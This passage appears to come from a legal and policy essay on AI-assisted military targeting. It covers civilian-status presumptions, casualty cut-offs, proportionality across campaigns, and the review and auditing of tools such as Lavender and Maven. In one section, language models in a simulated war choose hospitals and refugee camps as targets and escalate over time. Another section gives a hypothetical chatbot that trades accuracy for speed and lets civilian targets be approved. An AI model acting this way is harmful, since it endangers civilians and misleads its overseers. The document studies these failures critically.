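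Some critics think the change goes too far. Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption applies in every case, while the treaty's rule applies only in cases of doubt, and they consider it unsettled whether customary law contains such a presumption. A military lawyer writing in the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, complains that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that legal advisers cannot tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also finds that the update creates confusion about how to implement it.

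The manual neither prohibits nor endorses a probability threshold of 80% or 95% for approving targets, but a threshold alone would not meet its other requirements. Its examples of feasible precautions include checking the reliability of the information behind a target, reviewing old approvals at reasonable intervals and confirming during the attack that the person is the intended target.

The update also refers to methods, such as those in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, for countering the biases that lead soldiers to misidentify targets. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth gutted the programme behind that plan, but that the Pentagon may partly restore it.

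Nasu and Watts ask whether a higher command could overcome the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. It could do so in part. If a headquarters knows that only fighters enter a certain camp, it can tell every unit to treat a confirmed sighting there as strong evidence. But it cannot decide in the same order that a particular man was the person sighted.

### Can a known error rate satisfy distinction?

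A commander can know that some of the people on a target list are civilians without knowing which ones. If that knowledge alone made an attack unlawful, no army could fight lawfully, because every army knows that its soldiers will misidentify some targets.

But Wolf writes that using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if an extremely high share of targets are wrongly flagged and human reviewers do not correct the errors. He does not say how high that share must be. A list that is 46% civilian would probably qualify. An attacker whose only evidence was the flag could hardly claim to have no doubt about anyone on the list.

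Even when the error rate is low, an attacker must take feasible steps to verify a target, because the duty of verification is separate from the rule on doubt. Suppose the army's existing information makes a man 99% likely to be a fighter, but a drone already overhead could show within ten minutes whether he is the local baker. The commander may have too little doubt for Article 50(1) to protect the man, but Article 57 still requires the commander to check with the drone if feasible.

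An army can also use known error rates to decide which targets need closer review. If people who score between 80 and 85 are misidentified much more often than people who score above 95, reviewers should spend more time on the lower group. Using the average error rate for the whole list to justify each strike would ignore that difference.

### One civilian in a hundred

Two lists can seem morally different even if every man on them has the same 1% chance of being a civilian. The first contains 100 men, and the commander knows that exactly one is a civilian but not which one. The second contains 100 men who are each 99% likely to be fighters, independently of one another.

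If the commander attacks everyone on the list with one known civilian, he is certain to kill a civilian. If he attacks everyone on the other list, he will kill one civilian on average, but there is a 37% chance that all 100 men are fighters (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Many people would find it worse to attack when an innocent man is certain to die.

That difference is hard to defend when each strike is considered separately. Every man faces the same risk on both lists, and the commander has no more reason to think a given man is a civilian on one list than on the other. If a 1% doubt is small enough to permit a strike on the second list, it seems small enough on the first.

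The best reason for treating the lists differently is practical. Someone who knows that there is exactly one civilian usually knows something about him, whereas an error rate taken from past results doesn't help identify any particular civilian. If an informant has reported that a doctor is visiting the camp, for example, the army can look for a doctor. It has not verified its targets until it has done what it feasibly can to find him.

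The distinction also fades as the list grows. If a list has 10,000 men who are each 99% likely to be fighters, the expected number of civilians is 100. If the errors are independent, the true number will almost always be between 70 and 130. A commander who approves these strikes can no longer say that perhaps no civilian will die, because he knows that his list includes about 100 civilians as surely as the other commander knows that his includes one.

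Software errors often share a cause, which makes the number of people wrongly flagged less predictable. If the program has misread the effects of a mass evacuation, it may wrongly flag hundreds of displaced people at once. The error rate might still average 1% over the long run, but it could be far higher on a single day's list.

### The argument about statistical evidence

Philosophers of law have long debated a similar problem. In a 1979 example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a prison yard take part in killing a guard. Prosecutors charge one of the 25, with no evidence except the numbers. The chance that he is guilty is 96%, but most people think a court should acquit him. They would often accept a conviction based on an eyewitness's testimony, although eyewitnesses may well be wrong more than 4% of the time.

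Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed one explanation in 1986, that evidence against a person should be causally connected to what he did. A witness names the prisoner because she saw him strike the guard. The count of prisoners has no such connection to what he did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the related argument in 2012 that if this prisoner had been innocent, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the numbers would have been the same.

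If this reasoning applies to war, the list with one known civilian is objectionable when the commander's only evidence against each man is that 99 of the 100 are fighters. It is less clear that a targeting score has the same defect, because it uses facts about the person himself, such as his calls and movements. Whether it does depends largely on why those facts are true of him. If he changes phones because the group orders its members to, the evidence has the right connection to his membership. If he changes phones because shelling keeps forcing his family to move, he would have the same score whether or not he had ever met a fighter.

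Evidence about an individual can also be weak. In the example of 2.3 million people, a civilian had only a 1% chance of being flagged, so a flag was some evidence that a person was a fighter. But nearly half the people flagged were civilians, because fighters were such a small share of the population. An army therefore needs evidence that is connected to the person and strong enough to overcome that imbalance.

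Defenders of scoring argue, with good reason, that human identification is probabilistic too. Wolf writes that anyone who relies on proxies can know only that a person is a target with a certain probability. This applies to a soldier who recognises a uniform as well as to a program that counts phone calls. An informant may lie, and a sentry may mistake a shovel for a rifle. Wolf also sees no inherent reason why software would make more mistakes than people. An army that could never act on a probability could never attack anyone, and replacing an accurate program with a less accurate analyst on principle would lead to more civilian deaths.

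The reply defeats any general objection to acting on probabilities, but not the objection that some evidence has too little to do with the person. Soldiers can make the mistake of relying on such evidence even when no computer is involved. A patrol that shoots a man because most men in his village are fighters reasons the same way as Nesson's prosecutor. The American manual's rule about males of military age forbids the crudest version of this reasoning.

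The comparison with criminal courts also has limits. A conviction blames and punishes the defendant for a past act, while an attack on a fighter is meant to stop the enemy from fighting. A court can acquit whenever the evidence is poor, but a commander who holds back for that reason may lose soldiers. These differences may justify acting in war on evidence that would not support a conviction, though less so when the attacker has time to collect better evidence.

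A program and a group of analysts could be wrong equally often but about different people. Analysts differ, so one may correctly identify a civilian whom another misjudges. A program applies the same rule to everyone, so if that rule treats displacement as suspicious, the risk of error falls heavily on displaced families, and running the program again will flag the same people.

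## Standing limits on expected civilian deaths

Approving a category of people and a minimum score settles, at best, whom an army may attack. The army must still decide how many other people may die in each attack. Armies often make that decision in bulk too, by fixing a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior commander. Soldiers call this number a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. To apply it, staff must first estimate how many civilians each strike would kill.

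### Estimating the harm

NATO uses the American estimation method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) explains in detail. The Pentagon has since revised this instruction, and Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes a later edition as classified, so some details may have changed. Before an attack, staff have to answer five questions:

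1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could we reduce the harm with a different weapon or method of attack and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

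Analysts work through up to five levels of estimate. Suppose a row of houses stands near the warehouse that may hold rockets. At level 1, analysts draw a boundary around the warehouse and then a wide zone outside it, with a radius that covers the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If the zone contained nothing civilian, the result would be "low" and the estimate would normally end there. The zone includes the houses, so the result is "high" and the analysts go on to the next level.

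At levels 2 and 3, analysts shrink the zone by narrowing the choice of weapons. At level 4, they shrink it further by setting the bomb to explode inside the building or below ground, where walls or earth absorb the fragments. A low result at any level supports the attack only under the restrictions that produced it. If the houses still lie inside the zone after level 4, analysts estimate casualties at level 5 using population density tables. Sites that serve both civilians and the military always need a level 5 estimate, and analysts count everyone inside them as a civilian.

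People can still be hurt in a strike with a low result. At the first three levels, analysts accept a risk of just under 10% that the warhead's fragments will kill or seriously wound a person standing in the open in summer clothes. The method also does not account for weapon malfunctions or for passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict.

The estimate also depends on identifying the target correctly. According to the instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification. If software has wrongly flagged a man as a fighter, analysts will leave him out of the civilian count.

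Old information can also make an estimate inaccurate. Under the 2009 rules, analysts could not use imagery more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The imagery reportedly used for the school at Minab was about seven years old, far older than either limit allowed. The public record does not show whether the same limits still applied in 2026.

The Joint Chiefs call the estimation method a balance of science and art, and warn commanders not to mistake its values for "ground truth". CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise presents estimation as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

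### Who decides, and what they may approve

A cut-off for expected civilian deaths can determine who decides on a strike without determining whether they should approve it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal on American cut-offs. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with 30 expected civilian deaths reportedly needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure for urban strikes was 35. Later cut-offs were sometimes as low as zero. Under a cut-off of zero, any strike that might kill a civilian went to a senior commander, who could still approve it.

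Used this way, a cut-off is a sensible precaution because it sends the gravest cases to people with more authority, and usually more staff and a wider view of the war. A commander who expects 12 deaths under a cut-off of 30 may decide without higher approval, but he must still refuse the strike if 12 deaths would be excessive. The fifth question in the American method therefore covers excessive harm and higher approval separately.

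A limit on expected civilian deaths becomes a permission if officers stop asking whether the harm is excessive. An officer who approves a strike because its 12 expected deaths are below a limit of 30 has checked only that he has the authority to approve it. The written order may look the same whether or not officers weigh the harm, so an inspector would have to examine how they use it. If officers regularly refuse strikes below the limit, they are probably weighing each one. If they never do, they may be treating the limit as a permission, or planners may have removed the doubtful strikes earlier.

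A cut-off also gives staff a reason to keep estimates low. If the cut-off is 30, an analyst whose first estimate is 31 may recheck his assumptions, arrive at 29, and no longer have to call headquarters. Inspectors could look for this by checking whether estimates cluster just below the cut-off.

The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, after using them against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It told Defense Daily that the removal was one of the lessons of that campaign. Defense Daily also reported that officials and advocates of civilian protection later discussed whether to bring the values back or adopt a non-numerical way of gauging the risk.

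### The allowances reported in Gaza

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules of engagement immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The main finding, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, was that mid-ranking officers could order strikes on a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. The military could therefore attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, when previously it could attack them only when they were alone outside. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

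Officers had given +972 Magazine similar figures in April 2024, saying the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The figure of 20 has better support than the claim of 20-second reviews because two separate investigations reported it, though they may have shared some sources.

Israel does not deny that it changed its rules, but it told the New York Times that its forces had always fought lawfully. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* adds that the military pointed to Hamas's practice of embedding itself among civilians. That practice makes almost any attack on Hamas more dangerous to civilians, but under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to them.

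The military had also responded to the +972 report in an April 2024 statement, which said that its procedures require the advantage and expected harm to be assessed for each target, and that it does not make these assessments by category. If officers followed those procedures, the figure of 20 only limited their authority, as the American cut-offs did, but if they approved strikes because the estimate was below 20, it served as permission to strike. It is not clear from the published accounts how often officers did one or the other.

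A scale that rises with a target's rank has some merit, because killing a brigade commander usually brings more military advantage than killing a guard. But rank is only a rough guide to a target's value. One junior militant may be the only person who can repair a rocket launcher, while another may have stopped reporting for duty. The scale also doesn't account for whether the army could attack the same man tomorrow on an empty road.

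### Five deaths for two different targets

Proportionality depends on the military advantage of each attack, so the same number of expected civilian deaths can be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. An army that treats a standing limit of five expected civilian deaths as permission could therefore approve unlawful attacks.

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Expected advantage | Result under the limit | Likely result under the proportionality rule |
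|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew about to fire rockets at a city | 5 | Prevents an imminent attack | Approved | Lawful |
| Courier asleep at home | 5 | Delays some messages for a day | Approved | Unlawful |
| Headquarters directing a major offensive | 8 | Disrupts the offensive | Sent upward | Possibly lawful |

The limit fails in the courier's case because it doesn't depend on what his death would achieve. Reducing it to two would help only if two civilian deaths were not excessive for any target on the list. To ensure that the limit never allows a disproportionate strike, a commander would have to set it low enough for the least valuable target it covers, which may mean zero if the list includes couriers and guards.

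A very low limit can still be useful if strikes above it go to a more senior officer. For example, officers could approve strikes with no expected civilian harm themselves, and a superior would weigh the military advantage of every other strike against the expected harm. Even then, a strike with one expected death may be unlawful if waiting an hour would avoid that death without losing any military advantage, because the duty to minimise harm applies even when the harm would not be excessive.

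Most limits count only deaths, but the proportionality rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property. A strike on an empty apartment block might count as zero expected deaths even though it would leave 200 people homeless.

An expected number of deaths can hide how the risk is distributed. A strike that gives each of 20 people a one in four chance of dying has five expected deaths. So does a strike with a one in ten chance of killing all 50 people in a shelter. A commander may reasonably believe the second strike needs more thought, but a limit of five expected deaths treats both the same.

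### Judgement and computation

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees the cut-off value as part of a long trend of armies turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds and statistical models. She accepts that targeting software can sometimes help protect civilians, but warns that its speed and scale could reduce proportionality to a computation. Commanders could then be left with decisions that are not legally justified, even though an algorithm appears to justify them.

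A standing limit can be dangerous even when everyone understands that it is not the law. People tend to judge later information by the first figure they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who is allowed to accept 20 civilian deaths might see an estimate of eight as good news and stop looking for a way to reduce it. Without the limit in mind, he might have questioned whether those eight deaths were necessary.

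People who rely on numbers can also overlook what nobody has measured. In the Vietnam War, the American military tracked its progress by scoring villages on enemy presence and government control. Officials entered subjective judgements and sometimes manipulated the data, so the scores looked more reliable than they were. A casualty estimate could mislead in the same way if it rested on a guess about how many people sleep in a house.

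The best argument for using numbers is that judgement without them can be arbitrary. Given the same house and the same fighter, one experienced commander might accept three civilian deaths and another might accept 30. Neither has to explain the difference if they record only that the harm was "not excessive". The Joint Chiefs want every command to use the same estimation method, partly for consistency. A written estimate can also be compared with the number of civilians who died, and a written limit gives a legislature or a court something specific to question.

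This defence succeeds for estimates but only partly for limits. How many people are likely to die is a factual question, and refusing to estimate the number does not make a commander's judgement more humane. Whether those deaths would be excessive is a value judgement that depends on the target. A common limit would make commanders more consistent, but they could all make the same mistake about the courier. Commanders could keep much of the benefit by recording the estimate, the advantage they expect and their reason for accepting or refusing the harm. Dorsey's objection would then apply only if recording the reason became a formality.

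### The attack "considered as a whole"

Several states have declared that they will judge military advantage over a whole attack, not separately for each bomb. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it stated that military advantage means the advantage anticipated from the attack "considered as a whole", not only from isolated or particular parts of it. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, among others, made similar declarations. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" military advantage in its definition of the war crime of disproportionate attack.

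The Allied bombing around Calais before the Normandy landings in 1944 supports this view. The bombing was partly meant to persuade the Germans that the invasion would come there. A raid near Calais might have achieved little locally, but it contributed to a deception that protected the landings, so judging the raid alone would have missed most of its value.

If a commander adds up the advantage in this way, he must add up the harm as well. Suppose an enemy division can advance over any of ten bridges, so that destroying nine would not stop it. Each strike is expected to kill five civilians. The commander may count stopping the division as the advantage of the whole attack, but he must compare it with all 50 expected deaths. If he instead compares stopping the division with five deaths for each strike, he counts the same advantage ten times.

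The declarations mention only the advantage, so a state could claim that it may still count harm strike by strike. That claim is hard to defend under the wording of the proportionality rule, which compares the harm expected from "an attack" with the advantage anticipated from it. Nothing in the text suggests that "attack" has a broader meaning for advantage than for harm.

Combining strikes can also hide a bad one. Suppose planners add a strike on an eleventh bridge, which the division cannot reach, and it would kill 20 more people. Seventy deaths might still not be excessive for stopping a division, but the strike that caused the last 20 would achieve nothing. The commander should therefore ask what he would lose by leaving out each strike, as well as whether the attack as a whole is proportionate. The duty to minimise civilian harm supports removing the eleventh bridge even if the total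 number of deaths is not excessive.

How much is counted as a single attack also matters. A government that treated an entire war as one attack could claim that victory outweighed almost any number of civilian deaths. That approach conflicts with the requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct". The declarations also refer to an attack, which most readers would take to mean something smaller than a war. Ten strikes planned together to isolate one division fit that description far better than a year of unrelated strikes on suspected militants.

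### A thousand strikes at five deaths each

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians and each within its standing limit. The expected total is 5,000 civilian deaths. Perhaps no one in the chain of command considered whether the campaign justified that total, because each officer saw only the estimate for his own strike.

In the *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks on military objectives that cause incidental civilian harm might together breach international law, even if each attack alone was doubtful but not clearly unlawful. The judges reasoned in paragraph 526 that the cumulative effect could endanger civilians excessively. They did not need this point to decide the case, which concerned the deliberate massacre of Muslim civilians in the Bosnian village of Ahmići in 1993, so it carries less weight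 than a ruling.

The committee on NATO's 1999 bombing called the passage a progressive statement of the law but found its practical meaning ambiguous. It did not think a series of lawful attacks becomes a crime merely because there are many of them. It preferred to read the passage as calling for a comparison between the total number of civilian victims and the goals of the campaign.

The committee counted about 500 civilian deaths in a campaign with 10,484 strike sorties, and concluded that these totals did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. That is roughly one death for every 21 strike sorties. The example of 1,000 strikes has about a hundred times as many deaths per strike, although sorties and strikes are not exactly equivalent.

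Some simple arithmetic shows when the committee's objection holds. Pretend that harm and advantage could be measured on one scale, and that the harm h of a strike is excessive if it is more than k times its advantage a. If every strike meets the condition h ≤ k × a, then adding all the strikes together gives:

total harm ≤ k × total advantage

Under these assumptions, proportionate strikes cannot add up to a disproportionate campaign. The law has no such scale, but the argument is still useful because it depends on the strikes' military advantages adding up, and in a long campaign they often do not.

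An armed group may replace its dead, so that killing the 900th junior fighter achieves much less than killing the ninth. Officers may also credit each strike with the same advantage, such as weakening the group's hold on a town, even though the whole series achieves it only once. Meanwhile, the harm of each strike may grow as hospitals fill up and people die of wounds they would have survived in the first week of the campaign.

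A standing limit stays the same until someone changes it, even if circumstances change. Five expected civilian deaths might have been proportionate for most targets on the first day and excessive for most of them by the hundredth. Even in the committee's terms, the later strikes would then be individually unlawful, and the problem would be that nobody had reassessed them.

The army also needs to reassess its estimates. Suppose it counts civilian deaths after its first 100 strikes and finds an average of eight per strike when it had expected five. A reasonable commander could no longer expect five from the next strike of the same kind. If he left the estimates unchanged, the whole campaign would kill about 8,000 people instead of the predicted 5,000. These errors will not cancel out if they share a source, such as a map that shows families as having left the area when their phones are dead.

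An army could deal with much of this by also setting a threshold for total civilian deaths across a campaign. When expected or recorded deaths reached, say, 200, a senior commander would have to review the standing limit, the estimates and the advantage that further strikes would bring. The threshold would have to work only as a trigger for review, because staff who treated it as a budget might feel free to use up what was left.

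### Language models in a simulated war

The software could also increase expected harm if armies ask it to recommend strikes. Drinkall tested this in October 2025 with three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a fictional 14-turn air conflict. Each country could choose up to three of 30 actions per turn, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

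The list included five purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge and a power facility, which serve civilians but may also be lawful military objectives. Drinkall gave each of these ten a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real attacks and ranging from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Expected deaths per scored strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per scored strike, turns 10–14 |
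|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Every model chose some civilian targets and moved toward deadlier targets as the conflict went on. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The region made little difference to how often the models chose civilian targets. Civilian strikes were also a small part of what the models did. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, about 1.4% of that maximum.

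The setting may have encouraged violence, because half the listed actions were attacks. Drinkall acknowledges this. He did not compare the models with human officers, who might also have escalated. Developers have since released newer models, and an army would probably adapt a model before using it. The results are therefore weak evidence about any system in service today.

The benchmark also could not test proportionality, because strikes on military targets carried no expected civilian deaths and Drinkall did not measure the military advantage of any strike. The scores show only which kinds of target the models chose.

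A standing limit of 20 deaths would have blocked all five civilian targets in this simulation, but only because their assigned death tolls were high. The limit would have allowed a strike on a working hospital if the expected death toll had been ten. A casualty limit therefore cannot replace a check that the target is lawful. A short trial also would not have shown how the models behaved later, since their choices were less deadly in the first four turns than in the last five.

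## Testing, audits and tiered review

An army that cannot examine every target closely may try to show that its targeting process as a whole is reliable. Its lawyers can review the software before anyone uses it, and its staff can test the software, check a sample of approvals and investigate strikes afterwards. Commanders can have reviewers spend most of their time on the target files most likely to be wrong.

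### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Kwik (2025) reports in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper for the Asser Institute, that relatively few states carry out these reviews. Many treat the review as a single step just before adoption, while Britain and Belgium repeat it during development. Kwik finds growing agreement that customary law contains a basic version of the duty, which matters for states outside the Protocol such as the United States and Israel.

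Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method of warfare". A program that ranks names injures nobody by itself, so a state could treat it like a map or a spreadsheet. But an army that attacks the people a program flags has arguably adopted a new method of choosing targets. Kwik assumes that reviews should cover such systems and leaves the doctrinal question open.

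A system might pass an Article 36 review and still be used unlawfully. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle satisfy Article 36, because the problem lies less in their design than in how the military uses them. Many lawyers judge a weapon by its normal expected use, so they might reasonably approve Lavender as a source of leads for analysts to investigate. If officers then approve each name after 20 seconds, as some have alleged and the Israeli military disputes, they are using Lavender in a way the lawyers never assessed.

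A tool's purpose can also change after the review. Maven began as a program for analysing video, and its operators found by experimenting that they could use it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it calls for a new review. They also point out that some models keep learning after deployment, so the version in use may differ from the one the lawyers approved.

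American policy partly addresses this problem. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, but it does not require this for ordinary decision support. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) applied the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to a hypothetical AI programme. They found that the core rules supported rapid updates and general cybersecurity, but gave weak or no guidance on when to retrain a model or how to manage a decline in its performance.

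A provision in the House's draft defence bill would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, says the Pentagon would then need some form of governance for the strike-planning software it used in Iran.

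### Repeating the assessment during use

Kwik argues that some failures will appear only in use, however careful the review, and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern on their traditional clothing. The testers had included regional clothing, but the error occurs only when the drone sees the pattern from a particular angle. Several platoons report mistakes, and each commander may dismiss his own platoon's mistake as an isolated accident.

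In the second case, officers use a chatbot to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the language model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. Nobody notices until an outside organisation reports a month later that many of the approved targets were civilian.

Nobody modified the software in either case, so a rule requiring a new review after a modification would not have helped. The army had instead learned more about how the system behaved. Kwik therefore proposes that lawyers treat every approval as provisional, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something new. They might ban the drones from regions where people wear that clothing, and withdraw approval for the chatbot altogether.

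Such a review could take longer than a month, so Kwik also gives commanders a part in it. Platoons would share reports of mistakes with one another, so they could see that the errors followed a pattern, and would send the reports to superiors who could intervene. The software would log its inputs and outputs for investigators, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

Kwik presents all this as best practice because the wording of Article 36 does not clearly require states to keep reviewing a weapon after adopting it. He also acknowledges that continuous monitoring would burden states with few resources. The existing rules on attacks may still lead to a similar result in clear cases. For example, a commander who has received ten reports of drones misidentifying civilians in one valley could hardly claim it was reasonable to keep using them there without changes.

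A fast campaign leaves little time for this kind of learning. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, according to an Airwars count cited by Just Security. At a steady pace, about three-quarters of those targets would already have been struck by the time a lesson that took a month to learn was available.

### What a test can establish

Testers show the software examples whose correct labels they already know and count its mistakes. According to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The figures are old and may not describe the current system, but they show that test results may not hold when conditions change, for example from summer to winter.

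In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress in September that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce substantially different outputs. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system that handles one case correctly will also handle a similar one correctly.

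They also need to decide what result is good enough. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow waivers of its ban on some autonomous weapons only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a human operator's in similar work. Early Maven would have failed such a test on tanks. The comparison is sensible for a single decision, but it doesn't account for volume. Just Security reports that with Maven, the American military could process ten times as many targets in a day. At the same error rate, that would mean ten times as many mistakes.

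### Auditing a sample of approvals

An audit examines the targets that staff approved in practice, so it can capture the combined performance of the software and its reviewers. Suppose an army has approved 10,000 targets. Auditors choose 300 at random, examine them thoroughly and find no errors. If the true wrong share is p, the chance of such a clean sample is:

P(no errors in 300) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

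If p is 1%, the chance of a clean sample is about 5%. A higher wrong share would make a clean sample even less likely, so the auditors can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%. As a shortcut, they can estimate this limit by dividing three by the sample size. But 1% of 10,000 is 100, so the clean audit is still compatible with up to about 100 wrong targets. To lower that limit to ten, the auditors would need a clean sample of nearly 3,000. At half an hour per file, this would take about 1,500 hours instead of 150.

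Finding a few errors raises the upper bound on the error rate. If three of the 300 targets were wrong, the best estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, or 260 targets.

The Israeli army reportedly checked several hundred names from Lavender and found that about 10% were wrong. Abraham reported that the sample was random. If it contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

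An audit of 300 files also leaves the other 9,700 unexamined. A commander may conclude from the audit that the process generally works well, but he will not know which of the 9,700 targets are wrong, so he must still do what is feasible to verify each one.

### Knowing the truth about a target

This arithmetic assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong target they examine. A factory inspector can test a light bulb by switching it on, but an auditor of target files often has only the intelligence that the original reviewer had. If auditors examine n files and recognise a fraction d of the wrong targets among them, the ceiling after a clean sample becomes approximately:

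highest plausible wrong share ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If auditors check a sample of 300 targets and find no errors, but would recognise only half of the wrong targets, they can rule out only an error rate above 2%. As many as 200 targets in 10,000 could still be wrong. If they cannot detect a certain kind of error, such as a civilian whose phone records look exactly like a fighter's, a bigger sample will not reveal it.

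A strike may destroy evidence by killing the person who could have explained his movements or burning the papers that would have shown what a building was for. The attackers may also read whatever remains as confirmation that they chose the right target. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike destroyed a white Toyota in Kabul. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) recounts that Central Command first said it was confident it had hit its target and had "no indication" of civilian casualties. Central Command cited large secondary explosions as a sign that the car had contained explosives.

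Journalists from the New York Times and the Washington Post then studied security camera footage, satellite images and the site, and spoke to witnesses. They found no evidence of significant secondary explosions. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike appeared to have killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An auditor relying on the military's first account would have counted the strike as correct.

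An army could get better evidence by auditing some targets before it attacks them. Auditors could choose approved buildings and homes at random and have drones watch each one for several days. This would measure the error rate and protect civilians in the sample. It would not work for targets that are about to move, and even several days of video might not establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. For some people, captured membership lists or interviews with prisoners might eventually settle the question.

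### A good average with a bad subgroup

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for one kind of target. In this invented example, we assume auditors know whether each of the 10,000 approvals was correct.

| Kind of target | Approved | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, launchers and military vehicles | 9,600 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Family homes | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All targets | 10,000 | 84 | 0.84% |

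The army meets a 1% error standard overall, although about one in seven of the homes is a mistake. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 12 homes, and there is roughly a one in six chance that none of those 12 would be a mistake.

Auditors can avoid this by sampling each kind of target separately and reporting a result for each. In this example, they could check all 400 homes. They still have to choose the right groups, because if displaced families account for most of the errors, a single result for "homes" would hide that too.

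Groups and error rates also change over time. Auditors who check 20 approvals a day would expect to find one error every five days if 1% of approvals were wrong, and one a day if that share rose to 5%. Small daily samples would therefore reveal a change sooner than a large annual audit.

### Investigating strikes afterwards

Investigating a strike can correct what an army believed about its target. Investigators need to hear of the possible harm, which often means accepting reports from residents, journalists and aid groups. They also need access to witnesses or images of the site, and a record of what the software proposed and what the reviewers saw. The findings must then reach the people who maintain the software and those who approve the next targets. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, cites as an example the official review of the Kabul strike,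 which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators could not do the same for an AI recommendation if nobody could trace how the system produced it.

NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment of every strike, but staff may not look for civilian harm. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan's finding that most American assessments focus on whether the strike achieved its military purpose. The military devotes too few resources to collecting the data, and the process is slow where the site is hard to reach. These gaps bias the feedback because many mistakes go unrecorded.

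The American offices responsible for this work have shrunk sharply. In July 2026, Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, quoted at length from the *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoW Office of Inspector General. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department. The inspector general had found that the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan and partly completed the other four, but later classified all 11 as "at risk" because progress had stopped.

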